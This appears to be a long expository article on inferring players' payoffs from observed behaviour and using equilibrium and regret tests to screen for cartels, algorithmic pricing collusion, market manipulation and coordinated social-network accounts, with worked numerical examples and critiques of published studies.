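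If the players were at a mixed equilibrium, Up and Down would have the same expected payoff, so 0.68x would equal 9.32 and x would be 13.7. The player's regret would be 0.33 if x were 10, but 2.08 if x were 17. A player who makes small mistakes is therefore more likely to have a low x than a high one. The weighted average of x was 10.2, and its true value was 10.

Over 108 sessions of such games, the average error was 2.04 with the weights, 2.84 with the least-regret value and 2.99 with the equilibrium estimate. In two-player games with two actions each, the last two estimates differ only because of rounding, so the improvement came from allowing for imperfect play rather than from replacing equilibrium with low regret.

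Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, search larger games for payoffs that minimise the players' total regret, which is zero exactly when the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than a standard forecasting model, but accurate forecasts do not show that the traders were at equilibrium.

### Players who make mistakes

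In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes and take each other's mistakes into account. Each player knows how often the others use each action and works out the average payoff of each of its own actions. Random errors then distort these payoffs, and the player picks the action that looks best. Unlike meter errors, these mistakes change what the players do, so the others respond to them.

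Researchers usually assume the logit form, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(λ × its average payoff). When λ is zero, players choose at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Foster gave language models a matching pennies game in which k sets Row's prize for playing Top when Column plays Left. With k at 8, the Nash equilibrium has Row playing Top 50% of the time and Column playing Left 12.5% of the time. The logit form with λ at 1, which allows for mistakes, predicts 84% and about 33%. Column's mistakes make Left more common, which gives Row more reason to play Top. Changing k can therefore help separate error from equilibrium, because Row's own prize affects its play only if players make mistakes.

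But a good fit can mean little. In this game, no single λ makes Row play Top more than about 85% of the time, so a model with one λ cannot match Claude Haiku 5.5, which chose Top in 95.0% of its decisions as Row and Left in 16.7% of its decisions as Column. Giving Row a λ of 8.8 and Column a λ of 1.8 makes the fit almost perfect, but only because two adjustable numbers are being used to match two frequencies.

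Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without limits on players' errors, quantal response equilibrium fits any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as players choose each action some of the time. Suppose action A pays 1 more than action B on average, yet a player chooses B 90% of the time. The theory can explain this if the player overestimates B by 1.1 in 90% of rounds and underestimates it by 9.9 in the rest. The errors average zero, and B looks better in 90% of rounds.

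One way to make the theory testable is to require that a player's errors be independent and identically distributed across actions. Actions with higher payoffs must then be more common, which rules out the example. *S Equilibrium* (2023) gives more general conditions that do not mention errors. Every action must have some chance of occurring, the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, an action must become more likely when its payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. The paper also gives a game in which no rule of this kind fits people's choices.

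Another way is to assume that the same player makes the same kinds of errors in related games, so that choices in one game limit which choices the model allows in another. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) does this by varying the prizes in matching pennies. It estimates both the errors and how much people valued money, without assuming a formula for either. Its test rejected quantal response for 30% of participants, compared with 70% under the usual, stricter assumptions.

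Many of the rejections under those assumptions may have been false. In simulations by Hoelzemann and colleagues, wrong assumptions could make a test with a nominal 5% error rate reject true quantal response play more than 90% of the time. The flexible test kept its error rate at 5% and nearly always rejected play from a different model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. Real participants also chose the action at the top of the screen too often, a bias ruled out by the usual assumption that errors average zero.

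### Players who agree

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available change would make one player better off without making another worse off. For the two firms, producing 4.5 units each is efficient, but the equilibrium of 6 units each is not. If both produce 4.5 units, an analyst who knows the payoffs can see that each firm is passing up a gain of 2.53 a round, which is hard to explain if each is only responding to the other's current output.

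If the payoffs are unknown, the same record also fits competition between two firms that would each produce 6.75 units on their own. An analyst who assumed low regret would estimate 6.75 instead of the true 9. A cost change could distinguish competition from profit pooling. If firm 1's cost rose by 1 per unit, competing firms would move to about 3.2 and 5.2 units. If the firms pooled their profits, firm 1 would stop producing and firm 2 would make 9 units.

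In *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) ask how a radar operator could tell whether a group of drones is coordinating. The radar's signal plays the role of prices, and the drones share one budget, which could represent a limit on how detectable they are together. The drones count as coordinated if they maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs within that budget. Each drone's payoff depends only on its own action. The test checks whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution for each drone separately.

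The players' inequalities share no unknowns, so the group passes the test exactly when each player's choices satisfy GARP. Drones that had never communicated would pass if each chose consistently.

The test cannot separate coordination from independent choice because independent choice is already efficient in this setting. Under the inequalities, player i's payoff can exceed its round t level by at most λ_t^i times the extra it spends at round t's prices. Dividing each player's inequality by λ_t^i and adding them up shows that the sum of payoffs, weighted by 1/λ_t^i, can rise above its round t level only if the group spends more than it did in that round. The group's round t actions therefore maximized this weighted sum within its budget.

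These weights may change from round to round, whereas Snow and Krishnamurthy's definition keeps them fixed. Fixed weights are a stronger condition than the one the inequalities check. Suppose prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1). Player 1 buys nothing and then (1, 0), and player 2 buys (0, 1) and then nothing. Each player satisfies GARP, but their total is (0, 1) and then (1, 0), the same record with which player B failed. A group with fixed weights acts like a single consumer, so it could not have produced this total. A stricter test could therefore look for signs of coordination in how the shared budget moves between players.

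*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends the test to noisy measurements with a statistical detector designed to minimise Type I errors. The detector helps when the radar tracks the drones imprecisely, but independent drones would satisfy the same inequalities even if the radar made no errors.

When players affect each other's payoffs, independent choices may be inefficient. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a linear test for this case. It checks whether the observed mixed strategies would be socially optimal under some set of concave payoffs that increase in the players' actions. The test does not require the players to be at equilibrium. When the strategies fail the test, the size of the failure measures how far play is from efficient, and a designer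 can adjust the rules of the game to reduce the gap. But a pass is not evidence of an agreement, because players who all want the same thing can reach an efficient equilibrium on their own.

### Cooperation that players learn

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, show how firms can reach low output without agreeing to it. Their players learn in long blocks of rounds:

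1. Each player forms a belief about how the others behave and responds to it, choosing better actions more often.
2. At the end of the block, the player may test this belief against what it observed.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the player may still try a new one, but it does so less often the more it expects to earn.

In the simplest version, a player tries a new belief after a pass with probability ξ^V, where V is the player's expected payoff and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. If ξ is 0.1, a player who expects a payoff of 1 tries a new belief 10% of the time, and a player who expects a payoff of 2 does so 1% of the time.

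As ξ approaches zero and testing errors become equally rare, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible. The worst-off player is the most likely to try something new and disrupt the equilibrium, so equilibria that treat one player badly tend not to last.

In repeated Cournot competition, this favours collusion. Firms can base their output on recent rounds, so each can restrict its output for as long as the others do. If firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe output accurately enough, then with suitable learning settings, every long-run outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest profit at the one-round equilibrium. Identical firms can get arbitrarily close to the monopoly profit. Two firms like those in our example would earn more than the equilibrium profit of 18, and possibly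 close to 20.25. With the same learning settings, a longer memory never lowers the least profitable firm's expected profit.

No firm in this model tries to maximise joint profit or sends a message, so someone auditing such pricing algorithms for secret communication would find none. A test for equilibrium in the repeated game would not flag the firms either, because they are close to equilibrium.

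Regret can mislead here because the figure of 2.53 is calculated as if firm 2 would have kept producing 4.5 units after firm 1 raised its output. In the repeated game, firm 2 might have responded by producing more, so holding back may have been firm 1's best choice. An analyst can check for this by looking at what follows an unexpected rise in one firm's output. A period of high output followed by a return to 4.5 units would suggest that each firm's restraint depends on the other's.

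Such a pattern would be evidence against simple error, but firms with an explicit agreement could punish each other in the same way. The early rounds may be more informative, because learners should try and abandon other arrangements before they settle. The theorem also covers only one family of learning rules, in the limit where players almost never explore, so firms that explore more often or learn differently may reach other outcomes.

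### Paying players to learn their payoffs

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how an analyst who can pay the players can work out their payoffs if they have low regret, even if they are not at equilibrium.

Suppose action A is worth 0.3 more to a player than action B. Raising the payment for B until the player switches can fail to measure this difference, because learners respond to past payments as well as current ones. A player that did much better than any fixed action in the early rounds can then choose badly for a long time and still have low regret overall, so its choices during that time may reveal nothing about the difference.

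Zhang and colleagues instead set the payments with a learning rule designed to minimize the player's total reward, while the player tries to raise it. The average payments settle at values that cancel the difference between the actions, so the average payment for B is 0.3 higher than for A. The analyst can read the player's preference from these averages.

With several players, the analyst also sends each one a signal before every round. The players must have low regret for each signal separately, which lets the analyst study one player at a time. The number of rounds needed grows as a fixed power of the number of possible combinations of actions. Two players with two actions each have 4 combinations, but twenty such players have over a million. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many rounds.

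With payments, the analyst can learn only how much a player gains by switching between its own actions. If two users enjoy each other's posts, the analyst can learn whether each would rather post or stay silent, but not how much each benefits when the other posts. This is enough to find the game's Nash and correlated equilibria, but not to test whether an outcome is Pareto-efficient, because that depends on how much the players help or harm each other. The method also requires players to have low regret, so it does not cover firms that limit output because they expect retaliation, like the two producing 4.5 units each.

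## Flagging suspect behaviour in markets

Firms that compete repeatedly can reach equilibria that are unavailable in a single round. Suppose our two firms each produce 4.5 units and earn 20.25, and each expects the other to return permanently to 6 units if either produces more. A firm that breaks the arrangement earns 22.78 once and 18 in every later round. It does better to keep producing 4.5 units if it values the next round's profit at 53% or more of this round's. Producing 4.5 units is then a best response, and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

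In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) use a classic theorem to show that if a market runs for long enough, equilibria of the repeated game can come close to any stable collusive outcome. A test that accepts any equilibrium would therefore clear many successful cartels. Screens for collusion instead test for competitive equilibrium of the single-period game, in which each firm's action is a best response to what the others are doing now, with no allowance for how they might retaliate later.

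Failing such a screen is not an offence. American courts generally require evidence that the firms agreed to collude, and the Supreme Court has said that reaching the same result without an agreement is not in itself unlawful. An authority can use a screen to decide where to look, but it then has to find other evidence.

### Bids that should be unrelated

In a procurement auction, firms bid for a job such as repairing a road. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount it bid. A firm's cost depends partly on things its rivals can see, such as its distance from the site, and partly on things only the firm knows. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, Bajari and Ye (2003) derive the conditions that competitive bids must meet in such an auction and test two of them.

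One condition is that bids are independent once the analyst controls for everything the firms can see about each other's costs, so one firm's bid should not help to predict another's. Phony bids can break this condition. If two firms take turns winning, one bids high whenever the other bids low, so their bids are negatively correlated.

The other condition is exchangeability, which means that bids depend on firms' costs and not on their identities. If two firms swapped locations and workloads, they would swap bids too, and a firm should respond to a nearby rival in the same way whoever that rival is. Cartel members that compete less aggressively with each other than with outsiders violate this condition.

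Bajari and Ye applied both tests to seal coating, a treatment of oil and gravel that makes roads last longer. Their data cover 495 public contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota between 1994 and 1998. The industry had a history of bid rigging. The owner of the largest firm had been sentenced to prison for it in the 1980s, and the owners of two others had paid fines. For 138 auctions with an engineer's estimate of the cost, Bajari and Ye predicted each bid from the firm's distance, workload and experience in the state, and from its rivals' distance and free capacity. They then checked whether the prediction errors of each pair of firms were correlated.

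Of the 23 pairs with enough joint bids, four failed the independence test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Three of these pairs met only two or three times a year. The fourth, firms 2 and 4, bid against each other 67 times, and their errors had a correlation of −0.52. Firms 2 and 5 passed the independence test but failed the exchangeability test. Firm 2's owner had received the prison sentence, and firm 5's owner was one of those who had paid fines.

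The first version of the analysis had produced many more failures. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors in the industry, who replied that knowing a state's regulations helps a firm. The final version therefore includes each firm's experience in the state. The contractors could not suggest a similar explanation for firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5.

To decide whether these pairs were colluding, Bajari and Ye compared the costs that each explanation implied. Colluding firms face fewer rivals and can charge higher margins, so the same bid implies a lower cost if the firms are colluding. Suppose three firms bid around 100, and each unit a firm adds to its bid carries a 5% risk of losing to each rival. A firm facing two rivals does best with a margin of 1/(0.05 + 0.05), or 10, so its cost must be 90. If two of the firms collude, each faces only one rival and does best with a margin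 of 1/0.05, or 20, so its cost must be 80.

Two owners of seal-coating businesses, with over 50 years of experience between them, told Bajari and Ye what profit margins they considered plausible. Collusion by either of the two suspected pairs of firms implied much higher margins, so Bajari and Ye put the probability of competition close to one. This conclusion depends heavily on the two owners' beliefs. Bajari and Ye also prove that if the firms' visible costs never vary, any bids consistent with competition are equally consistent with a cartel of some of the firms.

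A cartel that includes every firm can pass all their tests by having each firm multiply its competitive bid by 1.1. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, but the public pays 10% more for every job.

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied the independence and exchangeability tests to a cartel that had already confessed. From 1999 to 2005, every road builder in the Swiss canton of Ticino belonged to the cartel, and they rigged every contract. They had a written agreement and met every week to decide who would win. Yet 89% of the pairs of firms passed the independence test and 68% passed the exchangeability test. This may be because the cartel's rules awarded jobs mainly to firms that had free capacity and were close to the site, and those firms would often have won under competition.

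The independence test did better when Imhof kept only the auctions that one of the two firms had won, with 69% of pairs failing. But this selection can also create a correlation between honest firms' bids, because if one firm in the pair bid high, the other must have bid low to win. To use this version, an analyst would need to know how many pairs fail it in a competitive market.

### The gap above the winning bid

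*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) studies Japanese auctions for public works, about 7,100 held by 14 municipalities and about 78,000 held by a national ministry. In the municipal auctions, half of the losing bids were above the winning bid by no more than 2% of the reserve price, the most the buyer would pay. Yet surprisingly few were right next to the winning bid, and this oddity is the paper's starting point.

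If this gap is wide enough, it is inconsistent with competition. Suppose a firm bids 100 in each of 10,000 auctions and wins 2,000 of them. If it would still have won 1,990 by bidding 101, its revenue would have been 200,990 instead of 200,000, with ten fewer jobs to carry out. Its profit would have been higher whatever the jobs cost. A competitive firm that raises its bids by 1% must therefore lose at least about 1% of its wins, or about 20 in this case.

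A firm does not know its rivals' bids in advance, so a wide gap in a single auction proves nothing. But over many auctions, a firm that sees past bids should be right on average about its chances of winning. The argument holds even if costs vary between auctions and are correlated between firms, and even if the analyst does not know what information each firm had. However, the analyst must choose the auctions using only facts the firm knew when it bid. If the sample included only auctions that the firm won, for example, almost every bid would look too low.

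The same method can show whether firms would have profited from bidding less. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, bids 2% lower would have won 66% of the time instead of 23%. At those odds, a firm would gain from the cut unless the job cost it at least 97% of its bid. But the higher a firm's costs, the more it gains from bidding higher and winning less often. Bids 0.08% higher would have won about as often as the actual ones, so high costs cannot explain why firms did not raise their bids.

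Chassang and colleagues combine these conditions into an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive. If firms add at least 2.5% to their costs, the limit for Tsuchiura is 40%, with 95% confidence. It would have been 87% if they had used only the small increase. They also tested each of the 30 most active firms in each data set and found that at least some bids were not competitive for 18 firms in the municipal data and 24 in the national data.

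Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data. In three of the groups, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It persisted among the suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. These cases support the screen, but the authority did not use it to find them.

Chassang and colleagues consider several innocent explanations:

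- **Rounding.** If firms bid in round numbers, near misses would be rare at every price level. But the gap is much smaller among low bids, and there is no similar gap between the losing bids.
- **Renegotiation.** A firm might not mind bidding too low if it could raise the price later. But the payment for extra work is tied to the original bid, so a low bid also lowers any later payments.
- **Limited capacity.** A busy firm loses other opportunities by winning, which is a reason to bid higher. This makes it harder to explain why firms did not.
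- **Mistakes.** Random errors would fill the gap instead of creating it.

The screen cannot rule out the possibility that firms are consistently wrong about how their rivals will bid. It also cannot distinguish collusion by agreement from collusion without one.

### When firms learn about the screen

A cartel that knows about this screen could tell its losers to bid closer to the winner. *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2019) develops a test based on such close bids. Competing firms may also take turns winning, because a firm that has just won a contract is busy and may bid higher. But when two competitive bids are almost equal, which one is lower is largely luck. If the firm with less work in hand keeps winning these close contests, its lower costs cannot be the reason.

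Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, extended this test to auctions that score bids on quality as well as price. Under competition, narrow winners and narrow losers should bid the same price on average. Kawai and Nakabayashi found 242 Japanese construction firms that failed the test, and sent a random subset of them a letter explaining the test and the result.

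The firms that received the letter then passed the test, and the others continued to fail. But the recipients' prices and quality did not change significantly. More of the bids in their auctions were above the reserve price and so could not win. Firms that narrowly won also still tended to have less work in hand than those that narrowly lost. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms were probably still colluding and had learned to hide it, and they advise regulators to be careful about what they tell suspects.

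Chassang and colleagues argue that screens like theirs make cartels worse off even when firms know about the screens, because firms have to give up some collusive schemes to pass. Firms in the Japanese experiment did change how they bid, which is consistent with this argument, but a cartel with fewer schemes can still overcharge.

Simpler screens have a better record of leading to fines. Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), in *Screening for Bid-rigging*, looked for suspicious patterns in Swiss road-building auctions without any prior information about collusion. Unusually close bids are one warning sign in such screens, so bids of 100, 103, 104 and 105 are more suspicious than bids of 100, 110, 118 and 125. After this screening, the Swiss competition authority opened an investigation, and in 2016 it fined the firms involved. On the Ticino data, Imhof found that simple screens needed less information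 than Bajari and Ye's tests and missed far fewer cases. However, simple screens do not test for equilibrium, so a suspicious result does not by itself rule out competition.

### Auditing pricing algorithms

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating, so Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing each seller's record instead of looking for an agreement. Their audit uses a stricter measure of regret.

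Ordinary regret compares a seller's prices with the best single price, but calibrated regret allows a different replacement for each price the seller used. For example, the comparison might replace every 0.66 with 0.60 and leave the other prices unchanged. A seller passes if its calibrated regret approaches zero over time.

Their example shows why ordinary regret is not enough. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and seller 2 a cost of 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. If each seller sets one price for everyone, the equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose seller 2 charges 0.66, and seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

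| What seller 1 charges | Seller 1's average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers and 0.66 to others | 0.178 |
| The best single price, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers and 0.60 to others | 0.191 |

No single price would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no ordinary regret. Its private information earns it enough to make up for not competing for the other buyers. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret.

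Seller 2 would fail even an ordinary regret test in this example, because it would have earned more by charging about 0.57. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a case in which both sellers would pass that test. Neither has private information. One uses a common type of learning algorithm, and the other manipulates it into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet the ordinary regret of both approaches zero. Their calibrated regret could not both approach zero in this case, because when every seller's calibrated regret does so, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium.

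### What sellers must record

For each round, the seller has to record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its algorithm gave each possible price. The auditor does not need the algorithm's code or the other sellers' records.

The probabilities let the auditor estimate what other prices would have earned. Suppose an algorithm charges 0.60 with 5% probability in each of 1,000 rounds, and that it uses this price in 50 rounds and makes 20 sales in them. Each of those 50 rounds represents 20 rounds, so the auditor estimates that charging 0.60 throughout would have produced 400 sales.

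The 2024 audit required the algorithm to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. A seller might have good reasons to rule out some prices, for example by always charging 2.99 instead of 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For prices the seller never tried, it uses the least favourable sales figures consistent with the record, assuming only that a higher price never increases sales.

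Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.1 charges 0.50 in half the rounds and 0.60 in the other half, chosen at random. It sells to 44% of buyers at the lower price and 34% at the higher one. It never tries 0.55, so the auditor assumes this price would also have sold to 44%. On that assumption, 0.55 would have earned 0.198 per buyer, compared with 0.176 at 0.50 and 0.170 at 0.60. The seller's highest possible calibrated regret is therefore 0.025. If its sales at 0.55 would have been lower, it can show this by sometimes charging that price.

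This makes the seller responsible for showing that it is competing. With enough data, a seller with high regret cannot pass by withholding evidence, but a competitive seller that has tried too few prices may fail. Hartline and colleagues prove that any audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret carries this risk.

### What the audit misses

The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's cost and passes the seller if any cost in that range gives low regret. A seller can therefore pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. When seller 2 charges 0.66, seller 1's best single price is about 0.52, given its true cost of 0.1. If its cost were 0.26, its best price would be 0.60, so an auditor who considers 0.26 plausible could not object to that price.

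In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with Q-learning, a common learning method that had reached prices above the competitive level. The audit detected high regret when the range of possible costs was narrow but not when it was wide. The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, and note that regulators could require outside suppliers of pricing software to record the costs that sellers enter.

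The audit can also fail sellers that are not colluding, because an algorithm that sets prices badly has high regret too. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since good algorithms are readily available and a business has little reason to use a bad one. They also assume that the seller's cost stays constant. Their guarantees require a lot of data, so the audit suits busy online markets better than small ones.

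A more basic objection is that the audit, like ordinary regret, does not account for how rivals would react to a price cut, so sellers that keep prices high only because they expect retaliation fail it. As a judge, Stephen Breyer similarly asked how a court could order a firm to disregard its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues reply, in effect, that an algorithm can follow such an order more easily than a manager can. Known algorithms bring calibrated regret close to zero whatever the other sellers do.

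The audit is a proposed legal rule, and the enforcement that Hartline and colleagues describe relies on other evidence. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential information. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting altogether.

### Electricity in Ontario and Texas

The Ontario study used the group test because no one knew the players' payoffs. Gharehshiran and colleagues found that each of the ten zones failed the single-player test over the 79 days.

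They then asked how much noise each zone would need to pass. They accepted noise as an explanation for six zones, but the other four (Essa, West, Toronto and East) would have needed too much relative to their average consumption. They expected this kind of noise because the total consumption of many independent users tends to follow a normal distribution. But that describes how much consumption varies, not how inaccurately the meters record it, so the six zones may have been inconsistent too.

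The ten zones together passed the group test, without any allowance for noise. Gharehshiran and colleagues concluded that the zones' behaviour was consistent with a concave potential game and that they were probably playing one. Only the first conclusion follows from the test, because a group of ten can easily pass by luck. At the alternating prices used earlier, more than 40% of groups of ten players choosing at random for 79 rounds would pass. Ontario's prices were different, so the analyst would have to repeat the calculation with them to know how surprising the result is.

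The analyst should also check whether the province's total consumption satisfies GARP, because that alone would guarantee that the data pass the test. Cold weather or working hours could make the total satisfy GARP even if no zone responds to another.

The potential they recovered adds little. They used it to infer that the zones preferred power between midnight and noon, because the zones would give up more than one kilowatt-hour between noon and midnight to gain one between midnight and noon. But in a potential built by this formula, that rate of exchange is always the ratio of the two prices on one of the recorded days, and it is the same for every zone. The result therefore reflects the prices and is not separate evidence of what the zones wanted.

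In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) studied a Texas spot market in which power companies submitted hourly schedules of how much they would supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller had data on each company's generating costs, so they could calculate its most profitable schedule and compare it with the one it submitted.

Suppose a company can generate power for $30 a unit, and its rivals' offers leave it with sales of 1,000 − 10p units at a price of p. Its profit is (p − 30)(1,000 − 10p), which is highest at a price of $65, where it sells 350 units and earns $12,250. If its schedule leads to a price of $90 instead, it sells 100 units and earns $6,000, so it misses about half of the available profit.

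Hortaçsu and Puller found that companies with a lot at stake came close to the most profitable schedule. Smaller companies asked for too large a price increase before they would supply more, and so missed profits, probably because working out a good schedule takes effort and expertise that earn a small company less. A regulator who treated every departure from best response as suspicious would have investigated the small companies. The large companies could have passed this test while charging well above cost, as the company in the example does at $65.

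The Ontario researchers hoped to improve programmes for managing demand, and the Texas researchers wanted to know how well a theory of bidding described real companies, so neither study was designed to catch wrongdoing.

### Trading in securities

Some market offences depend on what a trader was trying to achieve. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. An honest trader may place and cancel the same orders because prices have moved. A method that inferred traders' objectives from their orders could therefore help regulators.

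In *Behavior Based Learning in Identifying High Frequency Trading Strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) classified traders by the rewards they seemed to be pursuing. They described the situation a trader faced at each moment and searched for the rewards that would make its orders the best response. In a simulated market for futures on the S&P 500 share index, the method distinguished high-frequency traders from others with more than 90% accuracy.

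High-frequency trading is legal, so this is only a first step towards detecting manipulation. In a simulation, the researchers know each trader's type and can check their results against it. A regulator would need confirmed cases of spoofing to do the same. Even then, the inferred reward would be weak evidence of the trader's intent, because different rewards can make the same orders optimal.

A much simpler observation did lead to enforcement. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that dealers in many heavily traded NASDAQ shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices to at least 25 cents. As Kawai and Nakabayashi recount, the dealers' quotes changed immediately after newspapers reported that they might be colluding. The US Justice Department sued 24 firms in 1996, and they settled.

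## Flagging suspect accounts in social networks

A platform that suspects a group of accounts can run decoy accounts, vary what the decoys do, and watch how each suspect account responds. Gharehshiran and colleagues simulated this in their 2015 study with three accounts, 20 observations, and two decoys that supplied the external signal.

In the simulation, malicious accounts play an equilibrium of a game with a concave potential, and normal accounts act at random. Groups that pass the equilibrium test are therefore flagged, whereas a screen for cartels flags those that fail. The test missed fewer than 5% of malicious groups, the limit guaranteed by its allowance for noise. But about 30% of normal groups also passed and would have been wrongly flagged, even after the researchers had tuned the signals to expose random behaviour.

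### Whether ordinary users act at random

Real users have favourite topics, friends and routines, any of which can make their choices consistent. Someone who responds the same way every round always passes the single-player test, because their actions in other rounds are identical and so could not have been better. Many ordinary users would probably never notice the decoys, so their recorded action would be zero in every round. Three such users pass the group test together.

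A single consistent user can also make a whole group pass. If 10% of ordinary users are consistent enough to do this, 27% of ordinary groups of three contain at least one of them. The true actions of these groups fit an equilibrium, so these groups pass at least 95% of the time, just as malicious groups do. If the remaining groups pass 30% of the time, about 48% of ordinary groups pass.

The model of malicious accounts is also open to doubt. Three accounts run by one operator may well pursue a common goal, which would fit a potential game. But a simple script that picks its targets at random would usually fail the test, so the platform would clear it.

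The same researchers interpret a pass quite differently in *Detection of Homophilic Communities and Coordination of Interacting Meta-Agents* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2016), where they treat equilibrium play in a concave potential game as the sign of a homophilic community, a group of similar people with ties to each other. That paper also includes an example with malicious accounts. A pass could therefore indicate a football club's supporters as easily as a ring of fraudulent accounts.

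### How many flags are right

Suppose a platform tests 10,000 groups, of which 1 in 100 is malicious, and the error rates match those in the simulation.

| | Malicious groups | Normal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 2,970 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 6,930 |

Only 95 of the 3,065 flags (3%) are correct. For half to be correct at the same detection rate, the share of normal groups that pass would have to fall from 30% to just under 1%.

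The platform could test each flagged group again on a new record to remove normal groups that passed by luck. If normal groups pass only by luck, 77 malicious groups and 24 normal ones would pass five tests in a row, so 76% of the groups still flagged would be malicious. But retesting doesn't remove normal groups that contain a user with steady habits. If 10% of ordinary users are consistent in this way, about 2,100 normal groups would pass all five tests, and fewer than 4% of the groups still flagged would be malicious.

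A common correction for running many tests would add to the false flags here. It divides the permitted Type I error rate by the number of tests, but in this setting a Type I error is a missed malicious group. With 10,000 tests, the correction would raise the threshold for noise, so more groups would pass the test and be flagged.

To limit false flags, the analyst has to start from the hypothesis that a group is normal. One way is to simulate many normal groups, calculate the relaxation Φ each needs to pass, and flag a real group only if its Φ is lower than that of nearly all the simulated groups. This still requires a realistic model of normal users and long records, because groups that pass with no relaxation all have a Φ of zero and cannot be ranked if records are short. At the alternating prices used earlier, up to 90% of groups of three random players would pass with no relaxation over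 20 rounds. About 280 rounds would be enough to bring that share below 1%, which is over nine months if each round is a day.

The platform also has to decide which accounts to test together. A thousand accounts can form 166 million groups of three. If 30% of these groups passed the test, the platform would flag about 50 million, so it needs other evidence to choose which groups to test.

### Picking out one account

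In the simulation, either all three accounts in a group are malicious or none are. A real group may contain one malicious account and two bystanders. If the malicious account's choices are consistent, they can make all three accounts pass the test, and a platform that suspended the whole group would be wrong about two of them.

Testing each account alone would help in that case. At the alternating prices, only 3.4% of random players pass the single-player test over 20 rounds. If a platform had 30,000 accounts with error-free records, and 300 of them were malicious and individually consistent, it would flag all 300 and about 1,020 normal users. About 23% of the flags would be right, and each would identify a single account. But malicious accounts that respond to each other may fail the test when tested alone, and an analyst would want a group test for those accounts.

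Which players fail the test can also depend on how the analyst describes their actions. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles applied the single-player test to six auctions from a 2011 experiment at Princeton, in which 12 students used tokens to bid for questions that would help them in an exam. When the action consisted of the number of bids and the average bid, bidder 4 failed. When the average change in the bid replaced the average bid, bidder 11 failed instead, even though the students' behavior was the same.

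### Word counts on Twitter

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Aprem (2016), in *PAC Algorithms for Detecting Nash Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, used Afriat's theorem to build a test for groups of users, aiming to predict how information spreads. A function is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if an analyst with enough records will very probably find an approximation that predicts well for new signals of the same kind.

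Such guarantees come from a simple calculation. A rule that predicts the wrong response to 5% of signals has less than a 5% chance of being right on every one of 60 signals drawn at random. An analyst who tries many rules needs more records, because one of the rules might succeed by luck. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles report that the potential of a concave potential game is learnable if its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate.

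This guarantee applies to players already at equilibrium in such a game, and to signals that keep coming from the same source. It is about how well the analyst can predict a group's behaviour, so it sets no limit on how many innocent groups a platform would flag.

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles also applied the single-player test to real Twitter data covering 80 days from 1 January 2013, treating everyone who tweeted about certain brands as one player. The signal consisted of the number of tweets containing "Sony" and one divided by the number containing "PlayStation". The action consisted of the number containing "Microsoft" and the number containing "Xbox". The data passed the test, and the payoff they recovered gave more weight to "Microsoft" than to "Xbox", so they advised marketers to focus on the name Microsoft.

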